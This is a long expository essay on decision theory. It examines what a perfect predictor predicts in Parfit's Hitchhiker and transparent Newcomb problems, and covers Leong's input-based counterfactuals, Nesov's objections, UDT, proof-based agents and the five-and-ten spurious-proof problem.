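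The version of Newcomb's Problem with two transparent boxes has a similar difficulty. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* describes an agent who takes both boxes if box B is full and only box B if it is empty. No predictor can follow the rule of filling box B if and only if this agent will take one box. The predictor has to predict what the agent would do if she saw box B full, even if she never does.

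The driver's record does not settle what she predicts either. Everyone she has brought to town may have paid, but that would also be trivially true of a driver who left everybody in the desert. Arbital makes a related point about the boxes, that only people who saw a full box B have tested the predictor. Those who saw an empty one may protest that they would have left the $1,000 behind, and nobody can check. A perfect driver must bring no refusers to town and also be right about the people she leaves, which requires some fact about what they would have done.

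No real driver is perfect, but some could come close. Alignment Forum's wiki page *Perfect Predictor* suggests imagining the agent as a computer program and a predictor with access to its source code. A machine fault could still spoil the prediction, but a perfect predictor would be a reasonable approximation. In this version, the driver would have the hitchhiker's complete program, but she would still need to know what to work out from it.

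Nate Soares argues in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited exchange from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that impossible options are not unusual. He points out that a deterministic agent takes only one of the options it considers, so a full description of the agent would contradict its taking any of the others. But an agent who is still deliberating does not yet know which options are impossible, whereas the driver may already know that this hitchhiker is programmed never to pay.

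### Placing him in town by surgery

A hitchhiker who never pays anyone would refuse to pay the driver, so the driver leaves him behind. A theorist could still put him in town through surgery on the causal graph. Causal decision theory (CDT) sets the hitchhiker's act, but this surgery sets his arrival, so it cuts the arrow from Prediction to Arrival. This creates no contradiction, because the cut suspends the driver's rule.

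Leong objects that the surgery creates an impossible situation, and that what the hitchhiker does there need not be connected to any decision he makes in a possible one. This matters little if the hitchhiker always refuses, but it can matter if his response depends on how he reached town. Suppose that he pays only drivers who trusted him, and that in town he knows what the driver predicted. The surgery leaves Prediction unchanged, so he does whatever she predicted, whether that was "pay" or "refuse". Either prediction would come true, so the surgery does not determine which one she should make.

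The surgery also makes a perfect driver fallible. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about the counterfactuals of CDT. They imagine a causal agent, Carl, who takes both boxes in Newcomb's Problem against a perfect predictor and finds box B empty. Carl says that he would have left with nothing if he had taken only box B, but in that case the perfect predictor would have made a mistake. Likewise, if the driver predicted that the hitchhiker would refuse to pay and surgery puts him in town anyway, she has broken her rule of driving only people she predicts will pay.

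A commenter on *A Short Note on UDT*, Leong's follow-up post, defends this kind of construction. The commenter says people usually treat the desert and the town as separate scenes, each of which can be set up regardless of what happens in the other. An agent could then be in town, remember that the driver expected him to refuse and left him in the desert, and still decide to pay. This gives each hitchhiker a definite action in town. But someone at a cash machine who remembers being left in the desert has good reason to distrust his memory, and his behaviour may not show how he would treat a driver who had brought him to town.

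### The linked pairs of timeless decision theory

Under timeless decision theory (TDT), the prediction changes with the hitchhiker's output, so with a perfect driver only two combinations remain:

| Driver's prediction | Hitchhiker's output for "in town" | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | −$1,000 |
| Refuse | Refuse | −$1,000,000 |

In the second row, the person who refuses to pay is still in the desert, which is consistent with the driver's rule. Paying is better by $999,000. We can rank the two options by comparing the pairs, without describing someone who reaches town and then refuses to pay.

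Leong accepts this ranking but doubts that it explains the prediction. For the pairs to describe real people, something about a hitchhiker must put him in the second row. The driver cannot have detected that he gets no ride, because that is a result of the prediction. The driver also cannot have detected an actual refusal in town, because the hitchhiker never has the chance to refuse. The pairs show that prediction and output match, but they don't identify the property of the hitchhiker that makes the driver leave him.

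This is a fair criticism of how TDT is presented, but it does not show that the theory lacks such a property. TDT treats a decision as a computation with its input filled in, so even in the desert there is a fact about what the hitchhiker's way of choosing would return for the input "in town". A calculator has a definite response to a sum that nobody ever enters. The diagram's single Output node does not show the input, so it is easy to read "refuse" as describing an event in town. TDT can supply the detail Leong asks for without changing its ranking.

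Functional decision theory (FDT) makes the detail easier to see, because its model has a separate output node for each input. In the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares use for the transparent boxes, the prediction determines whether the node for "full" or the node for "empty" controls the agent's act. The same structure fits the hitchhiker. If *F* is his decision function, then

$$\text{Prediction} = F(\text{town})$$

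$$\text{Arrival} = \begin{cases}\text{town} & \text{if Prediction is "pay"}\\ \text{desert} & \text{if Prediction is "refuse"}\end{cases}$$

$$\text{Act} = \begin{cases}F(\text{town}) & \text{if he arrives in town}\\ F(\text{desert}) & \text{if he stays in the desert}\end{cases}$$

For the refuser, *F*(town) is "refuse", so the driver predicts a refusal and leaves him, and *F*(desert) determines what he does from then on. These statements are consistent because *F* can have a value for "town" even if he is never in town. He loses the ride because of the value of *F* for an input he never receives.

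Yudkowsky and Soares rely on such a value in another case, mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a secret that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts perfectly and starts the program only if the victim would pay on receiving the blackmail letter. Fiona, who follows FDT, would refuse, so she never gets a letter. The blackmailer leaves Fiona alone because of Fiona's output for the input "blackmail", even though Fiona never acts on that output.

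So the property Leong asks for is already implicit in the FDT model. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss why the driver should consult the response to an input that describes a contradictory situation. They use these responses to compare choices and do not try to define what a perfect predictor predicts.

### A driver who errs once in 10,000

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to give the refuser a small chance of reaching town. Leong imagines someone drawing a number from 1 to 10,000. The driver takes everyone if the number is 1 and otherwise predicts perfectly. Even if the number is 120, we can consistently imagine that it was 1 and that the refuser got a ride, so there is an ordinary answer to what he would do in town.

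The payoffs barely change. This driver never leaves a payer behind, so

$$\text{Pay: } -1{,}000$$

$$\text{Refuse: } 0.0001 \times 0 + 0.9999 \times (-1{,}000{,}000) = -999{,}900$$

Paying is better by $998,900, which is $100 less than with a perfect driver. As the chance of a mistaken ride shrinks towards zero, the value of refusing approaches −$1,000,000. A driver with a tiny error rate is therefore a very good substitute for a perfect one if the aim is only to compare a policy of paying with a policy of refusing.

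A driver who is almost never wrong is a worse substitute if the aim is to define what a perfect driver predicts, because the hitchhiker may respond differently to the two drivers. Suppose he pays drivers who are never wrong but cheats any driver who could have made a mistake. He refuses when the error rate is one in 10,000, when it is one in a million, and at every other rate above zero. Anyone who inferred his response to a perfect driver from these cases would wrongly conclude that he refuses to pay her.

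This hitchhiker has to know which kind of driver he has met. Learning this from experience would be slow, since a driver who erred once in 10,000 independent predictions would have about an even chance of getting 6,900 in a row right. If the hitchhiker receives the same data in both cases, he must respond the same way, and the substitution is safe. But descriptions of the problem usually tell him that the driver is perfect, and he can act on that information.

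### Checking whether his arrival is consistent

Leong considers and rejects a proposal in which the driver predicts only whether it is logically consistent for the hitchhiker to be in town, given that she takes nobody who would refuse to pay. If it is consistent, she can take him and expect payment; otherwise, she leaves him. She no longer has to predict what he would do in a contradictory situation.

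But something about the hitchhiker must still make his arrival inconsistent. The natural candidate is a commitment to refusing to pay if he gets to town, but Leong asks how anyone can be committed to an act in an impossible situation. Calling it a commitment to making the situation impossible doesn't help, since it is unclear what he would have to do to carry that out.

Soares thinks that an agent can have this kind of influence, and illustrates it with XOR blackmail. The agent has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfectly accurate and honest predictor sends her a letter in two cases only: the house has no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay. If she would refuse, the letter comes only when there are termites. It would then be contradictory for her to receive the letter in a house without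 termites, but the predictor has to consider that situation to find out whether she would pay. Refusing does not affect the termites, but it ensures that she never gets the letter when there are none, which saves her the $1,000 she would otherwise pay.

Soares writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". The agent never experiences the contradiction, because the predictor can infer from her disposition to refuse that the situation cannot occur. In the same way, the driver could imagine the hitchhiker in town, find that he would refuse and conclude that he cannot arrive. This gives the consistency check some content, but only because it again depends on what the hitchhiker would do in town, which is the question the check was meant to avoid.

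The check can also be hard to carry out. A program that always returns "refuse" is easy to check, but the contradiction may be harder to find in a longer program. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay about whether the worlds imagined under FDT are consistent, notes that FDT has no axiomatic system for deciding whether they are. It adds that failing to find a proof of consistency does not show that a world is inconsistent. Similarly, failing to find a contradiction would not show that the hitchhiker's arrival was consistent, so a perfect driver could not rely on a failed search alone.

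### Reasoning with the contradiction in place

In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply every statement. Many such logics reject the last step of the proof about the house, which infers "he gives the driver his house" from "he pays or gives the driver his house" and "he does not pay". The driver could then suppose that the refuser is in town without having to accept every statement about him, and impossible situations would no longer all be equivalent.

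She would still have trouble making a prediction. If the logic lets her combine "everyone I bring to town pays" with "I brought him to town", she concludes that he pays. She also knows that he never pays. She has avoided the absurd conclusion about the house, but she has two opposite answers to her question. She might choose between them by giving facts about his program priority over her own rule for giving rides. That would yield the right prediction, but only because of the priority rule, which closely resembles the surgery that suspends her rule.

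Leong raised other doubts in the discussion under *A Short Note on UDT*. There are probably several ways to reason about contradictory situations, and somebody would have to justify choosing one. The approach also assumes that the agent can represent such a situation, which many agents cannot do. A simple machine may have no logic for handling contradictions, but it will still respond to data it receives, even if only by crashing. Leong's solution is to ask how the agent responds to those data.

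### Choosing well is a separate problem

Defining the driver's prediction does not settle whether the hitchhiker should pay at the cash machine. Suppose the hitchhiker is a machine with a fixed table of responses, and its entry for "in town" is "refuse". It has nothing to deliberate about, but a perfect driver's prediction about it still needs a definition. If the driver is instead right 99 times in 100, the prediction has a clear meaning, but causal and functional theorists still disagree about whether to pay. A causal theorist could accept that the driver detects *F*(town) and still argue that paying wastes $1,000 once the ride is over.

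A perfect driver makes the choice harder to describe, because a hitchhiker who is certain that she is perfect and that she has brought him to town can infer that he will pay. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, a later post by Leong, observes that the transparent boxes likewise leave only one choice consistent with the problem. Leong therefore proposes asking whether the agent made the best choice instead of which choice to make. Comparing that choice with the alternative then requires dropping an assumption. A causal theorist drops the driver's perfection, and a functional theorist drops the hitchhiker's arrival.

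An agent who follows evidential decision theory refuses to pay a fallible driver once he sees that he is in town. If the driver is perfect, refusing has zero probability once the agent has arrived, so he cannot evaluate it. He pays because paying is the only act left to consider, without having found it better than refusing.

Soares thinks it is a virtue for an agent to be able to make a bad description of itself false. In his example, an agent may take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain, makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and leaves her with a $1,000 hospital bill. She is told that she takes the $100 only when a ray has struck her. An evidential agent believes this and takes the $1. Agents who follow CDT or FDT take the $100 anyway, so the description is false of them.

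A refuser can also contradict a description, in his case that a perfect driver has brought him to town. But this ability is useful only if what happens instead is better. Taking the $100 makes the agent $99 richer than taking the $1, whereas the refuser is left in the desert.

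## Asking about inputs instead of impossible situations

A hitchhiker who never pays will never reach the cash machine if the driver predicts perfectly. But he could receive the same inputs anywhere, such as the sight of the town and the memory of the ride, and he would respond to them somehow. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Leong proposes that the driver predicts this response.

The proposal works because an agent can receive false data without any contradiction. A man could receive a letter saying he has won a lottery he never entered, and we can ask what he would do on reading it. Similarly, a refuser could receive data indicating that a perfect driver has brought him to town, even though that situation is impossible.

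Leong explained the difference between situations and inputs in the comments on his post. All contradictory situations are logically equivalent, so an agent who responded directly to situations would have to respond to all the contradictory ones in the same way, even across different problems. Inputs are the same only if their contents are the same. An agent can therefore respond differently to "A perfect driver has brought me to town" and "I see two full boxes", even if he could never be in either position.

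If the agent is a machine that crashes on this input, the driver can count the crash as a refusal, since she wants her money. She can do the same with a machine that is still calculating when she gives up waiting.

In a later LessWrong discussion, a sceptic objected that a function that nobody ever calls returns nothing, so it is wrong to say that it returns 0 or 1. The function indeed returns nothing, but the driver only needs to know what it would return. If a program always gives an answer, and always gives the same answer to the same input, then what it would answer to "the sky is green" is a fact about the program, and someone might prove it without ever running the program on that input. But if a human hitchhiker's answer also depends on chance, he has only a probability of paying, and nobody could predict him perfectly.

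### Leong's construction

Leong starts with what he calls world models with holes. Each is a list of facts about the world that leaves out how the hitchhiker makes decisions. Time 0 is when the driver finds him, and time 1 is after she has either taken him to town or left him. The rules of the problem say that he is in town at time 1 if she predicts "pay" and still in the desert if she predicts "refuse". Leong sets the fee at $50, but the standard $1,000 works equally well:

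| Label | World model | What the hitchhiker observes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time 0, in the desert, prediction not yet filled in | *o*₁: the rules, then the desert |
| 2 | Time 1, in town, the driver predicted "pay", his act not yet filled in | *o*₂: the rules, then the desert, then the town |
| 3 | Time 1, in the desert, the driver predicted "refuse", −$1,000,000 | *o*₃: the rules, then the desert, then the desert again |

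Unusually, the observations include the rules. Leong suggests imagining that an oracle tells them to the hitchhiker, who then knows that the driver is a perfect predictor the same way he knows he is in town, from data he has received.

A fact-derivation algorithm, *f*, takes a sequence of observations and returns the label of a world model, so *f*(*o*₂) = 2. Another function, *m*, maps each label to its model. The algorithm returns labels because putting a refuser's decision algorithm into the hole in model 2 makes the model inconsistent. It would contain both a perfect prediction that he will pay and his refusal. A decision algorithm that needed a complete and consistent model would then have no valid input, but any hitchhiker's algorithm can take a numerical label and return an act. Leong uses the same *f* for all hitchhikers, regardless of how they make decisions.

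To define the counterfactual, let *d*₀ be a decision algorithm that is consistent with the observations *o*, and let *d*₁ be one that is not. The world model *m*(*f*(*o*)) is consistent for *d*₀. What *d*₁ would do in that world is, by definition,

$$d_1(f(o))$$

For Parfit's Hitchhiker, *d*₀ can be an always-payer and *d*₁ a never-payer. The always-payer can be in town, so the observations he would have there are *o*₂. Giving the same observations to the never-payer produces *d*₁(*f*(*o*₂)) = *d*₁(2) = "refuse". The rest of the story follows from that:

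| | Always-payer | Never-payer |
|---|---|---|
| Response to label 2 | Pay | Refuse |
| Driver's prediction | Pay | Refuse |
| Where he is at time 1 | Town | Desert |
| What he has observed by then | *o*₂ | *o*₃ |
| Utility | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

The calculation isn't circular, because neither the label nor the hitchhiker's algorithm depends on what the driver predicts. She can work out the response in the second row before she decides whether to give him a ride. A perfect driver is then one whose prediction about any hitchhiker matches his response to label 2. The people she takes to town therefore do what she predicted. Her predictions about the people she leaves behind can also be checked against their responses to label 2, which her record of successful rides doesn't include.

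The construction also explains how an agent can commit to refusing in an impossible situation, which Leong had found puzzling. The agent commits to acting a certain way if it receives certain observations. If the never-payer did receive *o*₂, he would know that his model of the world ruled it out, but the model could be wrong, and he would still have to do something.

Two of the hitchhikers who caused trouble for other definitions are now easy to predict. The first pays perfect drivers but cheats any driver who could have made a mistake. The rules are part of what he observes, so "the driver is perfect" and "the driver errs once in 10,000" give different sequences, which can have different labels. His refusal to pay the fallible driver therefore no longer affects what the perfect driver should predict. The second hitchhiker pays only drivers who trusted him. Surgery on the causal graph put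 him in town without specifying what the driver had predicted, so it left open whether he would pay. Model 2 includes her prediction that he would pay, so he pays, and she predicts that he will.

Leong points out a possible difficulty when several sequences of observations lead to the same model. Suppose a hitchhiker would pay if he arrived by day but not if he arrived at night. If both arrivals have label 2, a decision algorithm that receives only the label cannot tell them apart, although the man can. Leong's solution is to include such details in the models, even when they seem irrelevant, so that day and night have separate labels. The driver then has to know when they would arrive.

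Using the same *f* for everyone is a larger simplification. A hitchhiker who cannot read road signs might have exactly the observations in *o*₂ and conclude that he was still in the desert. To predict him, the driver would need to know how he interprets data. She could then combine that with his decision algorithm into a single map from observations to acts. She would no longer need the labels to predict him, though they help explain why a refuser has a response to "in town".

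### Compatible and incompatible agents

In a short follow-up, Leong introduced terms for the cases that need this treatment. An input and the situation it represents are conditionally consistent if some agents could experience them and others could not. An agent is compatible with a situation if he could be in it, and incompatible otherwise. Being in town with a perfect driver is conditionally consistent because the always-payer is compatible with it and the never-payer is not. Being left in the desert at time 1 is also conditionally consistent, because the never-payer is compatible with it and the always-payer is not. Both agents could be in the desert at time 0, so that situation needs no special treatment.

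A compatible agent's response to the input is what he does in the situation, so the definition changes nothing in ordinary cases. When an agent is incompatible with the situation, his response usually explains why. The never-payer, for example, cannot be in town because he would respond to the town's data by refusing to pay.

The method needs at least one compatible agent, because every other agent is given that agent's observations. If the driver gave rides only to people who could draw a square circle, nobody could be in town, so there would be no observations to give. Leong hoped to extend the method to questions such as what would happen if the thousandth digit of pi were even. He thought asking about inputs would avoid the contradiction there too, but admitted that this gave few hints about how to answer them.

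### The same separation in updateless theory

After publishing *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Leong reread Dai's description of updateless decision theory (UDT) and found that it already did something very similar. He added a note saying so and described his contribution as exploring a part of UDT that people seldom examine.

A UDT1.1 policy specifies a response to every possible input, so even the policy of a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay includes a response to "in town". The driver in a UDT world program can get that response by calling the hitchhiker's program with that input, without first taking him to town.

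UDT and Leong's scheme differ in how they get from the input to a picture of the world. UDT uses the mathematical intuition. If the input is "in town", the output is "refuse" and the driver predicts perfectly, the mathematical intuition should give probability 1 to the history in which the driver leaves the hitchhiker in the desert, even though the input is "in town". Leong's *f* maps the same input to the label for the town, whatever the hitchhiker would do next. The corresponding model makes sense only for someone who would pay.

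Leong's version makes it easier to see that policies contain entries for contradictory inputs, as he intended. UDT handles uncertainty better, because Leong's *f* returns one label and no probabilities. Representing a driver who is right 99 times in 100 would require further models for her mistakes and a way to weight them.

A UDT agent also has a harder problem than Leong's driver. *Updateless decision theory*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, points out that the agent has to work out the results of its possible actions without yet knowing which ones it will take. The driver already has the hitchhiker's program. If she can run it on one input, she has her prediction and doesn't have to work out what would follow if the program gave a different output.

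### The dispute over impossible situations

The most sustained criticism came from a commenter who replied to both of Leong's posts. The commenter was almost certainly Vladimir Nesov, since the comments closely match the vocabulary of his earlier LessWrong writing about decisions and what depends on them.

Nesov objected to the claim that it is meaningless to ask what an agent does in an impossible situation. He argued that if an impossible input represents an impossible situation, working out the agent's response to the input is a way to reason about the situation. The idea might be confused, he said, but a confused idea can still have a meaning. Leong conceded that "meaningless" might be too strong, and said he applied it only to situations that count as the same whenever they are logically equivalent. Nesov agreed that one could make this technical distinction, which settles most of their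 disagreement about the word.

Nesov also questioned Leong's assumption that if you are in a situation, it must be possible. Suppose the driver makes her prediction by simulating the hitchhiker in town. If the simulated man reasons, "I am here, so she must already have given me the ride," he may conclude that he can safely refuse to pay. The real man then loses his ride because of his simulation's mistake. An agent should therefore be careful about treating what he sees as proof of where he is. Leong replied that this was close to an informal description of his own method, except that he distinguished a world model from a representation of one.

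Nesov's alternative was to take the agent out of the world altogether. The agent first looks for every place in the world where his decision appears, including any prediction that matches it perfectly, and removes himself from all of them. What remains is a world with gaps, which Nesov calls a dependence. The agent then puts each possible decision into the gaps and compares the results. If his decision is a policy, the world of the perfect driver looks like this:

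```python
def world(policy):
    if policy("in town") == "refuse":   # the driver's prediction
        return -1000000                 # she leaves him in the desert
    if policy("in town") == "pay":      # his act at the cash machine
        return -1000
    return 0                            # he is in town and refuses
```

Inserting "pay" gives −$1,000 and inserting "refuse" gives −$1,000,000. Neither policy reaches the last line, where the hitchhiker gets the ride for free. Neither policy leads to a contradiction, even if he is actually a refuser, because the inserted policy replaces his own program in the world and so can't conflict with it.

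On this view, a perfect predictor is no harder to handle than the agent himself, since she is just another place where his decision appears. Nesov thought imperfect predictors caused more trouble, such as one who is too weak to simulate the agent when the agent can work out what she will predict. He also admitted that it is difficult to find the places where an agent's decision really appears, because other things in the world can match it by accident.

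Leong agreed that removing the agent ranks the two policies correctly, but he still wanted to know what property of a hitchhiker matched him with the second result. He had the same complaint about the linked pairs in timeless decision theory.

Nesov and Leong were partly answering different questions. Nesov was thinking about an agent who has a decision to make and does not yet know what he will choose, while Leong wanted to say what a driver predicts about a fixed program that always refuses. When this became clear, Nesov accepted that something was wrong with Parfit's Hitchhiker as Leong understood it, and said UDT could not handle that version either. Leong thought UDT already handled it, although its supporters had never explained how.

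Leong's argument is stronger on this last point. In the program above, the driver still looks up the policy's entry for "in town". Nesov suggested filling the gaps with maps from observations to actions when an agent receives inputs, and such a map already specifies how a refuser would respond to the town's data. Nesov's method compares policies without constructing an impossible town, but it still uses their responses to inputs.

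Nesov also worried that Leong's approach discards the meaning of observations. If "in town" is only an index for looking up an entry in a table, the agent no longer treats what he sees as a description of anything. Nesov thought this might make it hard to discuss the moral worth of the situations that observations describe. He expected the approach to be easier to describe but harder to use in unfamiliar cases.

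Leong replied that he used observations as an index only for agents who could not be in the situation. The index is not arbitrary, because any compatible agent who received the same data would correctly conclude that he was in town. This explains why the driver should look up the refuser's response to those data rather than others. It is a weaker answer to the worry about moral worth. If the driver's simulation of the hitchhiker is detailed enough, one might care what happens to the simulated man, and a table entry gives no way to take his welfare into account.

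### When responses do not explain who gets a ride

Leong conceded in his follow-up post that some situations may be open only to agents with particular source code, regardless of how those agents would respond to inputs. Suppose the driver gives rides only to machines that run a program called Alpha, which pays when it gets to town. Another program, Beta, would also pay because it gives the same output as Alpha for every input, but it never gets a ride because its code is different.

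One can still say that Beta would pay if it received data indicating that it was in town. But this does not explain why Beta remains in the desert, and no change to its responses would get it a ride. Leong says UDT is not designed to solve such problems. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this one unfair, because the outcome depends on something other than the agent's behaviour.

Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, argues that some problems seem fair even though the reward depends on more than the program's output. In his example, a program returns A or B, and its reward depends on which it returns and on whether it runs for a short or a long time. A program that can quickly work out all four rewards can always get the best one, by choosing what to return and whether to answer at once or keep running. But if the best reward goes to a quick answer, the program may have no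 time to check its work. A program built to handle many kinds of problem may also be too slow for this one. Leong concludes that fairness can be a matter of degree.

A driver who gave rides only to people who would pay without hesitating would pose this kind of problem. The input method could handle her case if the hitchhiker's response included how long he took as well as what he did. It could handle Alpha and Beta only if the code counted as part of the response, but then there would be no difference left between how an agent behaves and how it is built.

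*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, another LessWrong essay, connects the two differently, by treating an agent's source code as dependent on his whole policy, including his responses to observations he may never make. If the hitchhiker supposes that he would refuse to pay in town, he also supposes that he has different code, even if he is still in the desert. This suits a driver who reads code to find out how people would respond. It does not help Beta, because a driver who cares only about the code still treats Alpha and Beta differently even though they have the same policy.

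### What Leong kept and what he changed

In 2019, Leong turned from what a perfect predictor predicts to how an agent should choose. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who sees two full boxes has only one consistent choice. Leong therefore proposed erasing some of the agent's knowledge until more than one choice was consistent.

Leong first erases the agent's decision. He must then also erase the fact that box B is full, since that would reveal her decision. Two consistent stories remain. In one, she sees a full box, takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. In the other, she sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. To compare these stories, Leong has to count the winnings of whoever is there at the end, whatever she saw, and not only those of the agent who sees the million. A causal theorist is unlikely to accept this, since an agent already at the cash machine would then have to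 count the outcome in which she is left in the desert.

Leong noticed that the predictor's behaviour in the second story still needed a definition, since an agent who takes both boxes can never see box B full. He went back to his 2018 post and had the predictor simulate the agent's response to an input that represents the inconsistent situation. The input method therefore determines what is in the box, while erasure lets the agent compare her options.

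Deciding how much to erase can be hard. In another of Leong's examples, an agent who takes one of the transparent boxes then chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, while an agent who takes both chooses between nothing and $10,000,000. If the agent forgets everything about how she decides, taking one box could bring her either $1,001,000 or $1,002,000, and taking both could bring her either $1,000 or $10,001,000, so the first decision no longer has a definite value. Leong's solution is to choose a policy for all three decisions together, and the best one is to take both boxes and then the $10,000,000.

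In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, Leong admitted that he had always found it shaky to require an agent to forget a full box in front of her, and that he no longer thought this was the best way to frame the problem. A commenter posted a short program in which taking both boxes was a consistent outcome. The predictor showed a simulated full box to a simulated agent, the agent took both boxes, and the predictor therefore left the real box empty.

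Leong did not dispute that the program worked. But the problem usually says that "you" see a full box, and he thought that changing this to "you or a simulation of you" needed a justification. He pointed out that a simulation can be accurate for this purpose if it makes the same decisions as the agent, even if it differs in every other way. The commenter then said that the two did not disagree, since Leong was trying to justify what people already did. The 2018 post also did this, by giving a reason for letting the driver call the hitchhiker's program on "in town".

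By December 2022, Leong was imagining someone outside the world making the choice. He assumed that an agent's brain state allows only one decision, so each alternative needs its own universe, with a different brain state and a different past. The outside chooser picks the universe with the highest utility, which Leong said strongly resembled timeless decision theory. His description is also close to a comment he received in 2018, that nobody changes the world by choosing and agents only discover which possible world they live in. He replied then that this left open what the driver predicts about someone who always refuses.

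The same reply applies to Leong's later picture. With a driver who predicts perfectly, there is one universe where the hitchhiker pays in town and another where she leaves him in the desert, and an outside observer would prefer the first. Leong thought that we can often build such universes from the description of a problem. But in this problem, the driver leaves behind anyone who would refuse to pay in town, so we still need to know how each hitchhiker would respond to being in town to tell which universe is his.

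## Working out what would follow from an output the algorithm never gives

The driver only needs to know what the hitchhiker's program returns for the input "in town". The hitchhiker has to compare paying with refusing, even though his program is fixed and returns only one of them for that input. If it returns "refuse", the statement that it returns "pay" is false in the same way as the statement that 678 × 987 is 669,168. To evaluate paying, he has to work out what would follow if the program did return "pay".

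Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible premise a counterpossible. When the impossibility is logical, writers on decision theory usually call it a logical counterfactual. Timeless decision theory (TDT), functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) need one for every option the agent rejects. In TDT and FDT, whoever draws the graph has to supply it, and in UDT the mathematical intuition does. Asking about inputs instead of situations explains how a program can respond to data about an impossible town, but not what else would be different if the program responded differently.

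Some counterpossibles seem easy to evaluate. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of P = NP, the unproved and widely doubted claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If P = NP were true, much of the encryption on the internet would fail, and this would still seem right even after someone had proved P = NP false. But in classical logic everything follows from a falsehood, including that encryption would be perfectly safe. A theory of logical counterfactuals has to explain why the first consequence is better than the second. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method that did this well enough for decision theory, and they were not sure that a general one exists.

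### Choosing by searching for proofs

One attempt replaces "what would follow" with "what can be proved to follow". In proof-based UDT, the agent has a description of his own program, A(), and of the environment, E(), which contains him and computes an outcome. He also has a list of possible outcomes, from best to worst. He takes the best outcome, *o*, and asks about each action *a* in turn whether Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves

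$$A() = a \;\rightarrow\; E() = o$$

The algorithm goes through a list of outcomes in order, starting with the first, and looks for an action that provably leads to that outcome. It returns the first such action it finds. If there is none, it moves on to the next outcome, and if it reaches the end of the list without finding one, it returns the action that comes first alphabetically.

With a perfect driver, the hitchhiker's list of outcomes is $0, −$1,000 and −$1,000,000. He finds no proof that either paying or refusing leads to $0, because a payer hands over the fee and the driver leaves refusers behind. Then he moves to −$1,000, finds a proof that paying leads to it, and pays.

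Nobody has to tell this agent where his program appears in the world. If the driver consults the duplicate called Copy, a proof that Copy always gives the same output as the agent's code is enough to connect the two, even if Copy is written in another programming language.

No program can decide in general whether a proof exists, so the agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice rather than provide a practical algorithm. A bigger problem arises if the driver makes random mistakes. There may then be no proof that paying leads to any particular outcome, and the agent has to go back to expected utilities. He would need probabilities conditional on his program returning "pay", but if it certainly returns "refuse", the usual formula for conditional probability divides by zero.

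Even an agent that finds every proof it looks for can do badly. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein describe a game devised by Slepnev, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player wins that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human knows only that UDT agents predict well. He writes 9, expecting the agent to predict this and write 1, and it does. The agent treats the 9 as fixed, even though the human chose it only because of how he expected the agent to respond.

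### The five-and-ten problem

The arrow in these proofs is material implication, the simple "if" that makes a sentence true whenever its first part is false. An agent who reads such sentences as counterfactuals can therefore go wrong in a very simple choice. In the five-and-ten problem, he can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and he gets whatever he takes:

```python
def U():
    if A() == 5:
        return 5
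    return 10

def A():
    if PA proves "(A() = 5 implies U() = 5) and (A() = 10 implies U() = 0)":
        return 5
    return 10
```

Let *P* be the statement that taking the $5 brings the agent $5 while taking the $10 brings him nothing. The agent looks for a proof of *P*. If there is one, he takes the $5, and otherwise he takes the $10. It seems that the search must fail, since the universe pays $10 to anyone who takes the $10.

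1. Suppose PA proves *P*.
2. The search then succeeds, so A() returns 5.
3. U() therefore returns 5, and the first half of *P* is true.
4. A() does not return 10, so the second half of *P* is true too, because its "if" part is false.
5. So if PA proves *P*, then *P* is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*".
6. By Löb's theorem, whenever PA proves a sentence of that form, it also proves the sentence itself. So PA proves *P*.
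7. The search succeeds, and the agent takes the $5.

The proof is correct, and *P* is true. PA also proves that taking the $10 would bring $10, which follows directly from the code for U(). Both implications hold because the agent doesn't take the $10. His mistake is to treat *P* as a description of what he would get if he did. Proofs of this kind are called spurious, and they are self-confirming, since the agent turns down the $10 because of *P*, which is true only because he turns it down.

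This agent is contrived, because he looks for one misleading sentence and ignores those that wouldn't mislead him. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a LessWrong post that credits Fallenstein with first noticing the danger, uses a similar set-up, in which a malicious searcher gives the agent a valid proof that some action is best and the agent acts on it. In a universe this small, an agent who searched in a sensible order might well find the non-spurious proof first. But he would be relying on the order of the search, since the spurious proof is just as valid.

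### Playing chicken and other repairs

The standard repair is called playing chicken with the universe. Before comparing any payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that he will not take some action. If he finds one, he takes that action at once. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a LessWrong discussion, states that under this rule, an agent who proves that he takes the $5 takes the $10 instead.

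The rule works because the second half of *P* implies that the agent leaves the $10. Under *P*, taking the $10 leads to $0, but under the code for U(), it leads to $10, and both can hold only if the agent does not take it. A proof of *P* in PA would therefore yield a proof that the agent leaves the $10, and an agent who plays chicken would respond by taking it. PA would then have proved something false about a short, checkable calculation, which it cannot do if it is consistent, so no proof of *P* exists for this agent. Benson-Tilsen, in *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014), shows that for a class of simple agents who know the order of their own search, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best behaviour.

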